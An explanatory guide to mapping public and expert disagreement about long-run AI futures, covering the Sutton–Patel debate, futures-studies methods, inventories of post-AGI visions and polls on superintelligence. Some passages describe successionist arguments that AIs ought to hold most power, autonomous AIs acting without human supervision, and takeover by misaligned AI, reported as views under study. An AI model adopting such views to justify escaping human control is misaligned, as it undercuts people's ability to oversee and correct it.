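# How to map disagreement about which long-run AI future people want

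## What people disagree about when they disagree about AI's long-run future

People disagree about which long-run future with artificial intelligence would be good. Some would welcome machines that eventually take over from humanity, some want people to stay in charge permanently, and others want to put off the choice until everyone knows more. Two people can also reject the same future for unrelated reasons, because "I want this future" combines several beliefs. Mapping the disagreement therefore means finding out who wants what, on what grounds, and what would change their minds. Several methods help with this, most of them from futures studies, the academic field that examines how people imagine and shape the future.

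In September 2025, for example, Dwarkesh Patel, who hosts a podcast on AI, interviewed Richard Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which systems learn from reward. Sutton argued that "succession" to AI, or to AI-augmented humans, is inevitable. His argument had four steps: no government or organisation gives humanity a single point of view about how to run the world; researchers will work out how intelligence functions; they will not stop at the human level; and over time the most intelligent things around will gain resources and power. Patel said he agreed with all four steps and with the conclusion.

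Sutton and Patel then disagreed about how to feel about this transition. Sutton sees it as a great transition in the history of the universe, from beings that replicate without understanding themselves to beings that other minds design, and he thinks people should be proud of bringing it about. He said we can choose whether to regard the AIs as humanity's offspring or as strangers. Patel replied that kinship is little reason to hand over power, since the Nazis were human and nobody would give power to a new generation of them for that reason. He wants the change to be good for humans, and because the Industrial Revolution and the Bolshevik Revolution were both change, he would want to know which kind to expect before supporting it.

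Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, the computer scientists who wrote *AI as Normal Technology*, took no part in that conversation. In *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, a joint statement published in Asterisk in November 2025, they agree with a group of much more alarmed forecasters that AI systems must not control critical infrastructure or make important decisions, and that outside auditors should check the companies. Judging by these policies alone, their aims are close to Patel's. But they expect a different world, in which AI spreads gradually, as electricity and the internet did, and people outperform the best AIs in many jobs for at least the next 50 years. They think no one can sensibly plan for what comes at the end of that gradual change.

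| | What they expect | What they want | What they think people can steer | Who they think may decide |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sutton | Succession to AI or augmented humans | A good succession, and pride in it | Their own lives and local goals, much more than the universe | No group should dictate the global future; change should be voluntary |
| Patel | The same | Change that is good for humans | The values AI starts out with, roughly as parents shape a child's | People now may pass on values such as honesty, even without agreeing on true morality |
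| Narayanan and Kapoor | Gradual change over decades | Useful AI, with people in control of critical systems | A good deal, through control mechanisms and audits | People rather than AI systems, with governments and auditors able to check companies |

The columns are the four things a stated preference can rest on: a forecast, a value, a view of what is feasible, and a view of who has the right to choose. Sutton and Patel make the same forecast but differ on the other three, which is easy to miss if their disagreement is described as one about "values". On who has the right to choose, Sutton asked how much control "a particular species on a particular planet" should have over the future, and warned that people who insist on their own version of it will end up in conflict. He also said that people who think the present is good will distrust change, and that he thinks the present is "pretty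 bad". If he came to believe that human institutions work better than he supposes, he might be less enthusiastic about change, even with the same values.

Patel and the two sceptics, by contrast, could resolve much of their disagreement with evidence but little of it with moral argument. According to Asterisk, Narayanan and Kapoor accept that their normal-technology framework will have failed or stopped being useful if developers build and deploy "strong AGI" within the decade. Strong AGI (artificial general intelligence) here means systems that can do virtually everything people can, as well as they can, but faster and cheaper. The forecasters on the other side expect roughly that. In the AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, they write that AI will probably enter a loop of improving itself within two to ten years, and that the loop will overturn any calculation about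 what AI cannot do.

### Possible, probable and preferable futures

Futurists have traditionally sorted ideas about the future into the possible, the probable and the preferable. Voros (2017), in *The Futures Cone, use and history*, expands these three classes to seven and draws them as a cone that widens from the present. The projected future, in which today's trends continue, is at the centre. The probable futures around it are those people think likely, usually because of trends. Plausible futures could happen given how we now understand the world. Possible futures might happen, but only with knowledge that we lack and may someday gain; his example is warp drive. Preposterous futures, which people say will never happen, are further out. The whole set, including futures nobody has yet imagined, is called the potential.

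Voros treats "preferable" as a judgement about what ought to happen. It can apply to any future from the projected to the preposterous, so preferable futures have no ring of their own. The other classes are also judgements, made in the present, so an idea can move to an inner ring over time. The Apollo 11 Moon landing went from preposterous to projected, and then it happened.

Apollo also shows that people can agree about what is coming and disagree about whether they want it. Chambers, in *Around the future in eighty worlds*, points out that civil rights activists in the 1960s attacked the government for spending millions on the programme while many Americans could not afford food or housing. A better forecast about rockets would not have answered them, because they objected to the government's priorities. Similarly, Sutton and Patel put succession in the same part of the cone but disagree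 over whether it is preferable. Narayanan and Kapoor put a rapid version of it much further out.

The "probable" ring is somewhat suspect this far ahead. Replying to Voros's article, John Verdon complained that many managers love to have consultants pull probabilities out of thin air because the numbers let them feel confident about a decision. He objected that one can determine a probability only if one knows the range of possible outcomes in advance, as with a die. That seems too strong as a general rule, since people can make and score forecasts about well-defined events a few years off. But it is a fair warning about predicting the state of civilisation in a century, where "probable" mostly expresses how confident the speaker feels.

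A preferred future is one that a person or group wants, as distinct from one they think possible or likely. A vision is a stated account of a preferred future and the reasons for it. Sutton gave one when he described a universe that passes from dust to stars, to planets, to life and then to designed minds. A trajectory is the course of development over decades or longer, including both the path and where it ends. Sutton is relaxed about the destination but wants any change to be voluntary. A handover that people chose would be a different trajectory from one forced on them, even if both ended in the same place.

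A scenario describes in detail one way events could go, and its makers offer it for comparison, not as a forecast. Readers often confuse scenarios with forecasts. *AI 2027*, which AI Futures published in April 2025, has strong AGI arriving in 2027, but three of its authors had median estimates of 2028, 2031 and 2031 when it came out. Asterisk reports that by November their estimates had moved to 2030, 2033 and 2035.

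### Why people agree more easily on disaster than on flourishing

*Mapping Positive Visions of Post-AGI Futures*, an overview on the Effective Altruism Forum, begins by observing that people agree more readily on what counts as disaster than on what counts as flourishing. It attributes this to the bad outcomes being recognisable failures, such as extinction, mass suffering or permanent disempowerment, which nearly all value systems condemn. Describing a good outcome requires choosing among many more possible arrangements and making value judgements on which people differ.

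Very different goals have the same preconditions. A monastery, a trade union and a company that hopes to settle Mars would each want a different future, but all of them need their members alive and free to act. Extinction would take that away from everyone at once, and no comparable event would give everyone what they want.

The evidence for the asymmetry is thin. The overview presents it as an observation, without polling to support it. The joint statement in Asterisk gives some support. It grew out of a two-day workshop in July 2025, where some of its authors looked for strongly held disagreements about the near term and, to their surprise, found none. The two camps went on to agree, among other things, that a rapid and secret jump in AI capabilities would be dangerous and potentially catastrophic, while still disagreeing "wildly" about what the long-term future will look like. But these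 are a handful of specialists, and their long-term disagreement is mainly about facts. Their case suggests that people can agree on dangers despite very different forecasts, but it doesn't show whether they can still agree when their ideals differ as much.

People widely agree on which futures would be disasters, but they disagree in at least one case that matters a great deal for AI. *Mapping Positive Visions of Post-AGI Futures* leaves out "successionist" visions, in which humanity produces flourishing AI successors and cedes the future to them. According to a footnote, this is because whether such a vision is positive at all is among the most contested questions in the field. The roboticist Hans Moravec held a view of this kind, and parts of the economist Robin Hanson's writing lean the same way. The overview lists permanent disempowerment among the things that nearly everyone considers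 bad, yet Sutton can see AIs holding most of the resources and power as an achievement.

Even when people agree on which disaster to avoid, most of the choice about the future remains. In one possible future, many communities each live by their own values, and somebody enforces the right to leave. In another, humanity has struck a permanent deal with far more powerful AIs and lives within a fixed share of the universe. Humanity survives in both, but a person who wants the first could regard the second as a defeat. The popular hopes don't narrow the choice much either. When the heads of AI companies describe success, they usually mention cures for diseases, clean energy and better education. *Mapping Positive Visions of Post-AGI Futures* accepts these as a baseline but argues that they leave open who governs, and that status stays scarce however rich everyone becomes.

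The ways people try to avoid disaster also favor some long-run futures over others. Someone who mainly fears that criminals or terrorists will misuse AI may accept a good deal of concentrated power to stop them. Someone who mainly fears lock-in, a state in which people can no longer change their values or institutions, or can do so only with extreme difficulty, will want power spread out and will tolerate some disorder to prevent it. Both are trying to prevent a catastrophe, but if either succeeds, they will also have partly settled the later choice of future in their favor.

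### Where the methods come from

The idea of studying what people hope for, as well as what they expect, owes much to the Dutch sociologist Fred Polak. His main work was published in Dutch in 1955 and in English in 1961 as *The Image of the Future*, translated by Elise Boulding. According to SF Encyclopedia's *Polak, Fred*, the book tried to show that positive images of the future preceded and accompanied every great transformation of Western society, from classical Greece through the Renaissance and the Reformation to parliamentary democracy. Polak also argued that a culture does not last long once its image of the future decays. In *Why Imagine The Future?*, Boulding describes how images have this effect. People constantly form images of what does not yet exist, these images inspire intentions, and individuals, enterprises and nations move towards what they have imagined through their daily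 choices.

*The Nature of True Freedom III*, an essay on shared images of the future, quotes a passage from the 1973 abridgement in which Polak writes that the rise and fall of images "precedes or accompanies" that of cultures. If images come first, they may be causes, but if they only accompany the change, they may be symptoms, since prosperous people tend to be hopeful. One scholar's selection from Western history is not enough to determine which is true. But mapping disagreement requires only the modest part of the thesis, that what people picture affects what they work for.

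Scenario planning has more practical origins in military planning. After the Second World War, the RAND Corporation helped the US military plan, and the work of Herman Kahn, a strategist there, made scenarios a standard tool. Royal Dutch Shell brought the technique into business and used it to get through the 1973 oil crisis. Voros traces an early version of the cone, Charles Taylor's 1990 "cone of plausibility", to the US Army War College.

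Critics soon asked whose future the planners had in mind. Robert Jungk was already writing about the colonisation of the future in 1954, and the critical futures studies that grew up in the following decades examined the assumptions and interests behind forecasts that looked neutral. Chambers applies this criticism to the cone. It starts from a single present, as if everyone's circumstances were the same, and it suits people who want to steer towards a destination they have already picked. She notes that one group of designers invites participants to look through the cone from both ends and then wear it as a dunce cap. The criticism also applies to AI, where the published visions come largely from a small circle of researchers and company founders whose circumstances not everyone shares.

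### What a finished map should let its user do

A good map should let its user see whether any two positions differ in forecast, value, feasibility or authority. The people on the map should recognise their own views in it, including those whose ideal the mapmaker finds repellent. The map should show which actions several camps support and each camp's reasons, because camps that support an action for different reasons may stop agreeing as more facts become known. It should also show who drew it and whose views are missing.

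One can test such a map by checking whether it predicts whose views would change if some event occurred, since a map that can't do this only lists opinions. For example, the table above implies that if developers deployed strong AGI next year, Narayanan and Kapoor would, by their own account, drastically revise their outlook, while Sutton and Patel would have the same disagreement as before, but with more urgency.

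Mapping this disagreement naturally starts with collecting the visions that people have proposed and measuring how many people want each one. The next step is to identify the forces that favour or resist each future, which Sohail Inayatullah's Futures Triangle sorts into pull, push and weight, and to build scenarios from them. One can then look for the source of each disagreement, partly by asking whether it would remain if both sides accepted the same numbers. After checking the methods for hidden values that the parties do not share, somebody has to decide what to do.

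## Collecting and classifying the futures that have been proposed

To make an inventory of visions, a researcher reads what people have written about the futures they want and records each vision in the same form. The form needs at least three entries: the outcome the writer wants, what would have to be true for it to work, and how the world would get there. The researcher can then group visions with similar entries. Each step involves choices that affect the finished map, and the choice of what to read probably affects it most.

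Essays in which the heads of AI companies describe success are an obvious source of proposed futures. *After AGI*, Foresight Institute's announcement of a 2026 workshop, summarises three of these essays. Dario Amodei of Anthropic envisions a century of biological progress in a decade, Sam Altman of OpenAI describes massive shared prosperity within a few years, and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind forecasts the end of all disease. Many people read these essays, but the executives who write them also sell the technology.

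Governments and interest groups write about AI's future too. Oldenburg and Papyshev (2025), in *The Stories We Govern By*, describe two studies of their documents. Bakiner analysed 302 responses to the draft of the EU's AI Act and found that groups framed their concerns in distinct and often conflicting ways. Bareis and Katzenbach compared policy documents from China, the United States, France and Germany. All four governments described AI as inevitable and disruptive but had different cultural, political and economic hopes for it.

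A collector who reads only recent work could also miss the most ambitious proposals. Rudolf Laine and Florence Hinder write in *Positive Visions for AI* that visions of AI's benefits have shrunk as AI has come closer. Alan Turing predicted that machine intelligence would make humanity look feeble, and the people who started the AI safety movement on a mailing list were discussing how to colonise the universe.

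### Turning a text into an entry

It is often hard to tell which outcome a writer wants, because people often recommend something without saying whether they want it for its own sake. For instance, someone who calls for enhancing human brains could have in mind either of two stories that Steven Byrnes distinguishes in *Four visions of Transformative AI success*. In the "stepping-stone" story, smarter humans work out how to make AI safe and then choose what comes next. In the "end-state" story, enhanced humans become the superintelligent beings of the future, perhaps by merging with AI.

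The two stories also depend on different conditions. As a stepping stone, enhancement could be modest, but it would have to arrive before very powerful AI. As the end state, it would require either that biological brains keep up with computer chips, which Byrnes doubts they can do, or that someone stop everybody from building more capable machines. A single entry for "human enhancement" would hide these differences.

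People's work is also a poor guide to what they want. Byrnes studies how to give autonomous AIs something like human social instincts, but he has mixed feelings about a world run by such AIs. He dislikes creating a new intelligent species when most humans don't want one, but he thinks it will probably happen anyway, perhaps within years, and that somebody should prepare. His research follows from his forecast more than from his preferences, so the collector should record forecasts and preferences separately.

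If a text doesn't address one of the three entries, it's better to leave that entry blank than to guess. A blank shows that the writer hasn't dealt with the question, at least in that text, and if many visions have the same blank, that is also a finding.

### Five clusters of positive visions

*Mapping Positive Visions of Post-AGI Futures*, a 2026 post, sorts positive visions of the world after AGI into five clusters and lists the assumptions and gaps of each.

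In one cluster of futures, abundance makes cooperation more worthwhile than conflict. If AI makes the economy many times larger, people gain little by fighting over shares of it, and AI agents that negotiate on their behalf make deals easy to reach. The main assumption is that power stays spread out enough that nobody can just take what they want. Cooperation is also more likely if people care less about each additional unit of wealth as they get richer, since someone who wants the whole universe, or wants to outrank everyone else, would still have reason to compete. Bargaining can be efficient without being fair, so those who start with the most may keep their advantage.

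Liberal pluralists hold that nobody, however wise, may impose their idea of a good life on others, including a superintelligent AI that is confident it has found the correct values. In the future they propose, communities live in their own ways and people can leave them. This assumes that a right to leave can still protect people when some parties are vastly more capable than others. Courts, treaties or some other institution would have to enforce that right against the most powerful, and the proposals include little detail about what that institution would be. A community could also create digital minds that never want to leave, however badly their lives go.

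People who favour waypoint futures think we know too little to make permanent choices about values. They want to reach a safe intermediate state, which some of them call "viatopia", and decide from there. They assume that what humanity would learn by waiting outweighs what it would lose by delaying, and that it can make itself safe without first making the choices it hopes to postpone. The second assumption is doubtful. To get the risk of extinction close to zero, people would probably have to settle questions about world government, space colonisation and the deployment of AI, which are among the questions that supporters of waypoint futures want more time to think about.

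Another proposed future is a cosmic bargain, in which humanity accepts a limited share of the universe from its AI successors in exchange for survival. The main assumption is that the AIs have some reason to make the deal and keep it. Humans might still control whether the AIs get released, for example, or the AIs might want other powerful agents to see them keep their word to a weaker party. But to trust the deal, people would need to read an AI's mind well enough to know that the AI would keep its word, and if they could do that, they could probably build an AI that shared their values in the first place.

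In the remaining cluster, AI-enabled preference extrapolation, AI systems would work out what people would want if they knew more and had thought for longer, and would then act on that. In the centralised version, which Eliezer Yudkowsky calls coherent extrapolated volition (CEV), one system looks for strong agreement across humanity and is supposed to stop, visibly, if it can't find any. In the decentralised version, each person has an AI that extrapolates their wishes and bargains with everyone else's. Both versions assume that the AI can extrapolate what people want without distorting it, which nobody has a straightforward way to check. Someone also has to decide beforehand whether animals and digital minds count.

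The post's author describes these five clusters as ingredients that can be combined, so they are not rival futures. The abundance cluster gives a reason why people might cooperate, liberal pluralism is about the rules they should live under, and waypoint futures are about when to make permanent decisions. Because one person could want all three, it makes sense to treat the clusters as labels and let one vision have several.

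Some of the clusters do conflict, though. Liberal pluralists deny that anyone has the authority to determine values for others, and centralised extrapolation arguably gives an AI that authority. Both might still lead to the same society, because the AI could find that most people, on reflection, would choose a liberal pluralist world. The two sides would still disagree about whether the AI had any right to set up that society, and a map that recorded only outcomes would not show this disagreement.

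Several visions fit none of the clusters well. For example, the philosopher David Pearce wants to re-engineer the biology that produces pain and depression, so that future minds would experience varying degrees of well-being instead. The clusters are mostly about who decides and under what rules, so his proposal is compatible with nearly any of them. Such cases are useful because they show which question the classification is based on.

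### Byrnes's four visions

Byrnes asks what people who work on AI should do now, and he groups them by the kind of mind they expect to be in charge. He describes four visions, which he warns are caricatures. In the first, AIs are helpers that do what their human supervisors want. In the second, AIs are autonomous and do whatever they think is best. In the third, enhanced biological brains do the important thinking. In the fourth, nobody builds transformative AI (AI powerful enough to reshape society).

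Helper and autonomous AIs differ in how much they decide for themselves, and Byrnes says there is no sharp line between them. He thinks human supervision could fall to nothing very quickly, because people who let their AIs make fast decisions for complicated reasons will have an advantage over people who insist on understanding each step. He also accuses supporters of helper AIs of sometimes being inconsistent, imagining close supervision when they think about safety and superhuman speed when they think about competition. Someone who wants helpers and someone who plans for autonomous AIs may therefore have the same preference and disagree only about whether the helper arrangement would last.

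According to Byrnes, most people at the companies that build language models have the helper vision, but more of them see it as a safe way to reach some later arrangement than as the long-term future. If he is right, a large part of the field has a vision of the next stage but has left the final one open.

The autonomous group is the strangest mixture. Byrnes includes supporters of CEV, people who work on whole brain emulation (running a copy of a particular person's brain as software), and two AI researchers who welcome a successor species, Sutton and Jürgen Schmidhuber. Supporters of CEV want human wishes to determine the future, which is the kind of control that Sutton questions. The grouping makes sense for Byrnes's purposes, since in each case the AI has to make decisions when there is no human to ask. But we can learn very little from it about which future the group's members would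 be happy with.

People who don't want transformative AI also disagree among themselves. Byrnes calls them an uneasy coalition of "don't build it ever" and "don't build it yet". Those who say "yet" mostly want more time to solve alignment, the problem of getting AI to pursue the goals its makers intend. Those who say "ever" would rather stay in the human world and improve it. They can campaign together for now, but if researchers solved alignment, many in the "yet" camp would presumably drop their objection, and the "ever" camp would have no reason to.

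### Three manifestos compared

Oldenburg and Papyshev compare texts more systematically. They use the idea of a "sociotechnical imaginary", the scholar Sheila Jasanoff's term for a collective vision of a desirable future that people expect science and technology to bring about. They took one manifesto-like text from each of three groups that differ in what they see as the main risk from AI, and asked four questions of each text. What kind of future society does it describe? Which groups win and lose, and which values does it emphasise? How does AI fit into the history of science and technology? How much can people still influence where AI goes?

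The text for the existential-risk group is *The Problem* (2025) by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). It warns that misaligned superintelligence would disempower and destroy humanity, and it calls for an international "off switch" that would let governments halt development. It presents the machines as the main danger, but also criticises AI labs and researchers for not taking the problem seriously. Oldenburg and Papyshev find that its highest values are safety and survival, and that it treats any better future as dependent on them.

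Oldenburg and Papyshev chose *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (2023), by the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen, to represent the accelerationists because accelerationists have fewer formal organisations. Andreessen believes that "everything good is downstream of growth" and that more technology can solve any material problem. Of the three texts they chose, this is the only one for which they use the word "enemy", and the enemy is a future of stagnation, fear and excessive regulation. Andreessen's heroes are entrepreneurs and engineers, and he dismisses many of his critics as Luddites or communists.

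The research philosophy that the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR) published in 2022 represents the critics of present-day AI. DAIR wants researchers to develop technology with marginalised communities, pay the people who take part, and start from what a community needs rather than what is technically possible. It opposes the existing concentration of power and the research and funding practices that maintain it. Of the three, only DAIR treats refusing to build something as valuable in itself.

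Oldenburg and Papyshev conclude that all three texts are deterministic, in the sense that each describes a future that is fixed unless people adopt the writer's own solution. That seems an odd use of the word, because MIRI predicts disaster if governments do nothing and asks them to act, which only makes sense if they can change the outcome, and DAIR explicitly rejects the idea that AI's course is inevitable. Each text does take a strong view of what happens by default. For a map of disagreement, it's more useful to record that default and the point at which each writer thinks people can still intervene.

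The comparison has other limits, some of which Oldenburg and Papyshev acknowledge. One text can't represent a whole movement, and they describe their study as a snapshot. They chose the groups before reading the texts, so they couldn't have discovered a fourth. The texts also have different purposes. MIRI describes a danger, Andreessen rallies supporters, and DAIR explains how it does research. MIRI's text is mostly about survival, but people there may want more than that. Yudkowsky, who co-founded MIRI, proposed CEV and wrote a series of essays about what would make a utopia worth living in.

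### One vision in all three schemes

CEV shows how differently the three inventories divide the field.

| Inventory | What it sorts by | Where CEV goes | What it sits beside |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Mapping Positive Visions of Post-AGI Futures* | Mostly, how people would arrive at a good future | Preference extrapolation | Personal AIs that bargain for their owners |
| Byrnes | What kind of mind is in charge | Autonomous AIs | Whole brain emulation and Sutton's successor species |
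| Oldenburg and Papyshev | What people see as the main risk | Existential risk, going by who proposed it | MIRI's call for an off switch |

The last placement is awkward because CEV would need an extremely powerful AI, and MIRI asks governments in its text to stop anyone from building one. The two are compatible if they are stages, with a halt now and something like CEV much later, but a scheme that sorts people by what they fear can't show that order. There may also be a step in between, since Byrnes reports that MIRI has expressed enthusiasm for enhancing human intelligence so that smarter people can decide what to do about AI.

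Which of the three schemes is best depends on the purpose. Byrnes's would help a funder who wants to know which research each vision needs. Oldenburg and Papyshev's would be better for predicting a fight over regulation, and the five clusters would be better for finding which groups could share a future. If two people look like allies under one scheme and opponents under another, it's worth asking which question they disagree about.

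### Destination visions and process visions

A destination vision specifies an end state, while a process vision specifies rules or conditions and leaves the end state open. *Mapping Positive Visions of Post-AGI Futures* calls a process vision a "generator". Cosmic bargains are destinations because the deal fixes who gets what. Liberal pluralism, waypoint futures and abundance-driven cooperation are processes, so their supporters could succeed and still end up in a world none of them had pictured.

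People who favor the two kinds of vision judge success differently. Those who want a particular destination would count any other outcome as a failure, and may be willing to close off other options to get there. For those who want a process, failure comes when people can no longer correct their mistakes, even if the world is pleasant at that moment. The two groups therefore disagree most sharply about lock-in, although a process may also need some rules that are very hard to change.

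It can be hard to tell whether a vision describes a destination or a process. Yudkowsky presents CEV as a starting process that should hand over to whatever people would want next, although it sounds like a destination in which humanity gets what it really wants. One test is to describe an unwelcome result and ask whether the vision's supporter would accept it. Suppose every community in a pluralist world freely adopted the same way of life. A consistent liberal pluralist wouldn't object, unless competitive pressure had effectively forced the communities into it. Someone who objects even to a free choice wants diversity for its own sake, and so has at least part of a destination in mind.

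### The missing transition

Of the three entries for each vision, the path is most often blank. *Mapping Positive Visions of Post-AGI Futures* finds that most visions describe a stable arrangement and skip the period before it, when AI is advancing quickly, the institutions for cooperation don't exist yet and it isn't settled who will hold power. In the abundance cluster, for example, cooperation may be worthwhile once everyone is rich, but people who see that moment coming might compete for power beforehand, and whoever won could prevent the cooperative world from ever arriving.

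An organiser of a separate workshop came to a similar view in *Summary of our workshop on post-AGI outcomes*, writing that nobody has proposed an especially plausible trajectory in which human interests are respected after AGI, and that the best plan still seems to be "ask AI what to do and hope property rights hold". This is one person's judgement, but that person had gathered people specifically to work on the question.

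One exception is *AI 2040*, a scenario from the team behind *AI 2027*. Toby Tremlett introduced it in a forum thread in July 2026 and described it as the team's best guess at how humanity should navigate the creation of superintelligence, rather than a prediction of what will happen.

*Strategic Visions in AI Governance*, by Delaney, Kostylew and colleagues, compares nine approaches to getting through the transition and rates each for feasibility and for how well it handles three dangers: takeover by misaligned AI, war, and a small group using AI to concentrate power. The approaches differ in how much governments are involved, how centralised AI development is, and how the major powers relate to each other. Better cybersecurity at AI companies looks desirable under almost all of them. Increasing America's lead over China looks less valuable under those that try to preserve an international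 balance of power.

Other researchers divide the same subject differently. *Strategic Perspectives on Long-term AI Governance* lists fifteen perspectives, while *Analysis of Global AI Governance Strategies* compares three strategies. The first is cooperative development, which works best if there is plenty of time and alignment is fairly easy. The second is strategic advantage, in which one side tries to stay ahead, and it carries the most inherent risk. The third is a global moratorium, which may be necessary if alignment is very hard but is the least viable.

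These policy inventories concentrate on the path and cover much less of what comes after it, while the long-run inventories have the opposite gap. Combining the two exposes conflicts that neither shows alone. For instance, a liberal pluralist has reason to worry about strategic advantage, because the winner could gain the kind of dominance that pluralists think nobody should have. A moratorium might also worry them if the body enforcing it became too powerful to remove.

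### What the collectors leave out

*Mapping Positive Visions of Post-AGI Futures* omits successionist visions on the grounds that they are so contested and that a serious treatment would need a separate post. The second reason is fair, but controversy is a poor reason to leave a vision off a map of disagreement. It would be more neutral to include any future that someone sincerely wants, and doing so wouldn't endorse it.

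The boundary is also hard to maintain. The post's shorter entries include merging with AI, which can lead to a world without recognisably biological humans. The post therefore includes only one of Sutton's two candidates for succession, AI-augmented humans, and leaves out AIs.

Without the successionists, the five clusters look like a debate about how humans can keep a good place in the future, with little about whether they should. The post's author does note that most visions are vague about whether humans stay in charge, become protected dependants or disappear, and that most treat AIs as tools or threats rather than as beings whose welfare might matter. Successionists have definite answers to both questions, so including them would have made it harder to leave the other visions vague.

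The choice of sources narrows the map further. The author says the visions come almost entirely from writing on AI safety, effective altruism, rationalism (the online movement around Yudkowsky's writing) and analytic philosophy. The post lists religious and non-Western visions as future work. In Oldenburg and Papyshev's account, Chinese policy treats AI as a tool for social stability and economic modernisation under central planning, a hope that none of the five clusters captures. The post also leaves out people who never want AGI, because it only covers worlds that already have it.

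These gaps affect the practical advice people draw from the map. The post's author recommends speeding up technology that helps people reason, negotiate and coordinate, because it looks valuable across nearly every vision. That may be right, but the claim covers only the visions in the collection. DAIR might refuse such tools if no community had asked for them, and people who want to stay in a human world might not want AI agents to bargain on their behalf. Before calling any action robust, a mapmaker should test it against visions from outside the original sources.

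## Measuring which futures the public and experts want

Published writing shows which visions exist, but not how many people hold them. Andreessen's manifesto, for example, doesn't show whether ten million people agree with it or only a few hundred investors. To find out how common a vision is, researchers have to ask people which future they want, including people who would never publish a vision.

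The usual way to measure which futures people want is a poll in which they rate statements. Pollsters can also make people choose between two things they want, or let them answer in their own words. Organisers of a citizens' assembly give a small group time to study the subject before it answers. Results can differ greatly between these methods, even on the same topic.

### Polls about superintelligence

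In 2025, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns to prohibit superintelligence, commissioned a survey of US attitudes to advanced AI. In *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025), the institute says it knows of no earlier large public survey on American attitudes to such systems. *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025) contains the full results. The firm Bryson Gillette interviewed 2,000 US adults between September 29 and October 5. Respondents first read a description of "superhuman AI", meaning systems that significantly exceed the best human performance at virtually all cognitive tasks.

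*Meghan Markle, Steve Bannon and Pope's AI advisor call for superintelligence ban* reports the answers. It was published by Transformer, a news site whose publisher receives donations from the institute. 30% of the adults surveyed thought nobody should ever develop superhuman AI, and 34% thought developers should do so only after confirming that they can control it and make it safe. Another 16% accepted development through normal business processes or as quickly as possible.

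A question like this can show roughly how many people object to superintelligence under present conditions, but not which future they want instead. The 30% who chose "never" could include people who want to stay in the human world and people who hope that enhanced humans will do the important thinking. Some of the 34% may want a safe superintelligence to run the world, and others may want it only as an adviser.

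Campaigners can also overstate poll results. In the Future of Life Institute's *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*, the institute's president, Max Tegmark, says that "95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence". He seems to have counted everyone as an opponent except the 5% who wanted development as quickly as possible. That would include everyone who was undecided and the roughly one in ten who would let companies proceed in the normal way.

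The institute asked more directly about the long-run human role in February 2026, in an online poll of 1,004 likely US voters. According to Future of Life Institute's *AI Principles* (2026), 77% preferred a statement that AI must stay under human control, with people deciding what to delegate and able to stop the system, while 11% preferred a statement that AI should have more independence because speed and scale matter. The poll also asked about banning superintelligence until scientists broadly agreed that it could be built safely and controlled, and the public strongly supported it. On the ban, 45% strongly agreed, 24% somewhat agreed and 24% weren't sure. Only 14% were unsure whether humanity must remain in control of AI, so people seem more certain about keeping control than about using this ban to do it.

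Asking a question from both sides can reveal views that a single question would miss. In a July 2026 survey by the University of Wisconsin–Madison (2026), 49.5% of Americans disagreed that creating AI would be wrong regardless of the benefits, but only 35.6% agreed that, given the benefits, it would be irresponsible not to create it. Some people evidently think that it is acceptable for humanity to build AI but that it has no duty to.

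### What people would give up

Survey respondents can rate nearly everything as important because they don't have to give anything up. In early 2026, Fathom, an AI governance nonprofit, tried to get around this by asking Americans in three steps about the future they want. Fathom's *AI Governance* describes the steps. Axios' *Americans want AI guardrails but resist key trade-offs, survey finds* (2026) reports that 2,036 people answered online between January 29 and February 4.

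Respondents first rated twenty principles for a good future with AI. The pollsters then attached a downside to each priority, such as accountability "even if this creates liability risks for companies". Finally, respondents had to choose between paired principles that might conflict.

Respondents rated child safety highest, with 90% calling it very important. Maintaining human reasoning rather than replacing it was also among the highest priorities. Attaching costs made little difference to the main results. 87% still considered accountability important, and 86% said the same of trust and verification. That is some evidence of a real preference, but it isn't a hard test, because liability falls on companies, which most respondents don't own. Some other costs, such as higher taxpayer spending, would fall on respondents themselves.

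Americans were much less united when a principle conflicted with their country's control over AI. The table compares several polls' questions about slowing or stopping the most advanced systems.

| Poll | What respondents considered | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Fathom, 2026 | Slowing AGI development until people understand the risks better | 83% support |
| Future of Life Institute, 2026 | Prohibiting superintelligence until there is scientific consensus on safety and strong public support | 69% agree |
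| Future of Life Institute, 2025 | Pausing advanced AI immediately until developers prove it safe | 64% support |
| Fathom, 2026 | International coordination on AGI, or full US control of its own AI | 49% to 41% |
| Axios, on Fathom's 2026 survey | International cooperation that requires the US to cede control | 34% support, down from 47% without that condition |

The samples and wording differ, so the rows don't form a precise scale, but the two ends come from the same survey and are far apart. A supporter of a global moratorium could quote the 83% and an opponent the 34%, and both would be reporting the responses accurately. Many respondents probably want a slowdown but haven't thought about what other countries would do in the meantime.

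Other choices come closer to describing a preferred future. By 66% to 23%, Americans would rather ensure that work keeps its meaning and provides economic security than let market forces decide. They like the idea of sharing AI's benefits but don't give it a high priority, and only 36% called public AI infrastructure very important. This low priority matters for visions of abundance, which often depend on sharing the wealth.

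Forced choices show what people put first, but not why. Someone might choose US control because they expect rivals to cheat on any agreement, or because they think a nation should govern itself even if every country would comply. The answers also have no real consequences, and people might choose differently if a treaty were actually proposed.

### Open-ended answers and deliberation

When people answer in their own words, they often mean different things by the same word. The PRISM dataset records what people in 75 countries want from AI systems. In 1,500 of its open-ended responses, 49% of people asked for truthfulness, and no other value reached 25%. But some of them meant claims with sources, some meant expert opinion, and some wanted the AI to give unpopular views. Respondents also disagreed about guardrails and how human-like an AI should be. Many distinguished between what an AI should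 do by default and what it should do on request, a distinction they couldn't express if they could only pick the better of two answers.

These views are more about today's systems than about the long run. But they suggest a difficulty for preference extrapolation, in which an AI works out what people would want on reflection. The AI would have to start from wishes like these, and people may want incompatible things even when they use the same word. Open-ended answers are also harder to count, because somebody has to interpret and group them first.

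Deliberation gives people time to change their minds. In *What Do We Want From AI?* (Issues in Science and Technology, Spring 2026), John P. Nelson argues that opinions about a new technology may change quickly as people learn about it, while the values behind them stay fairly steady. In a citizens' assembly, people chosen by lot hear evidence, discuss it and write recommendations. According to DemocracyNext's *New Paper*, organisers around the world have run over 1,000 such processes, and growing evidence suggests that they reduce polarisation and produce well-reasoned recommendations. These processes are also slow and expensive to run.

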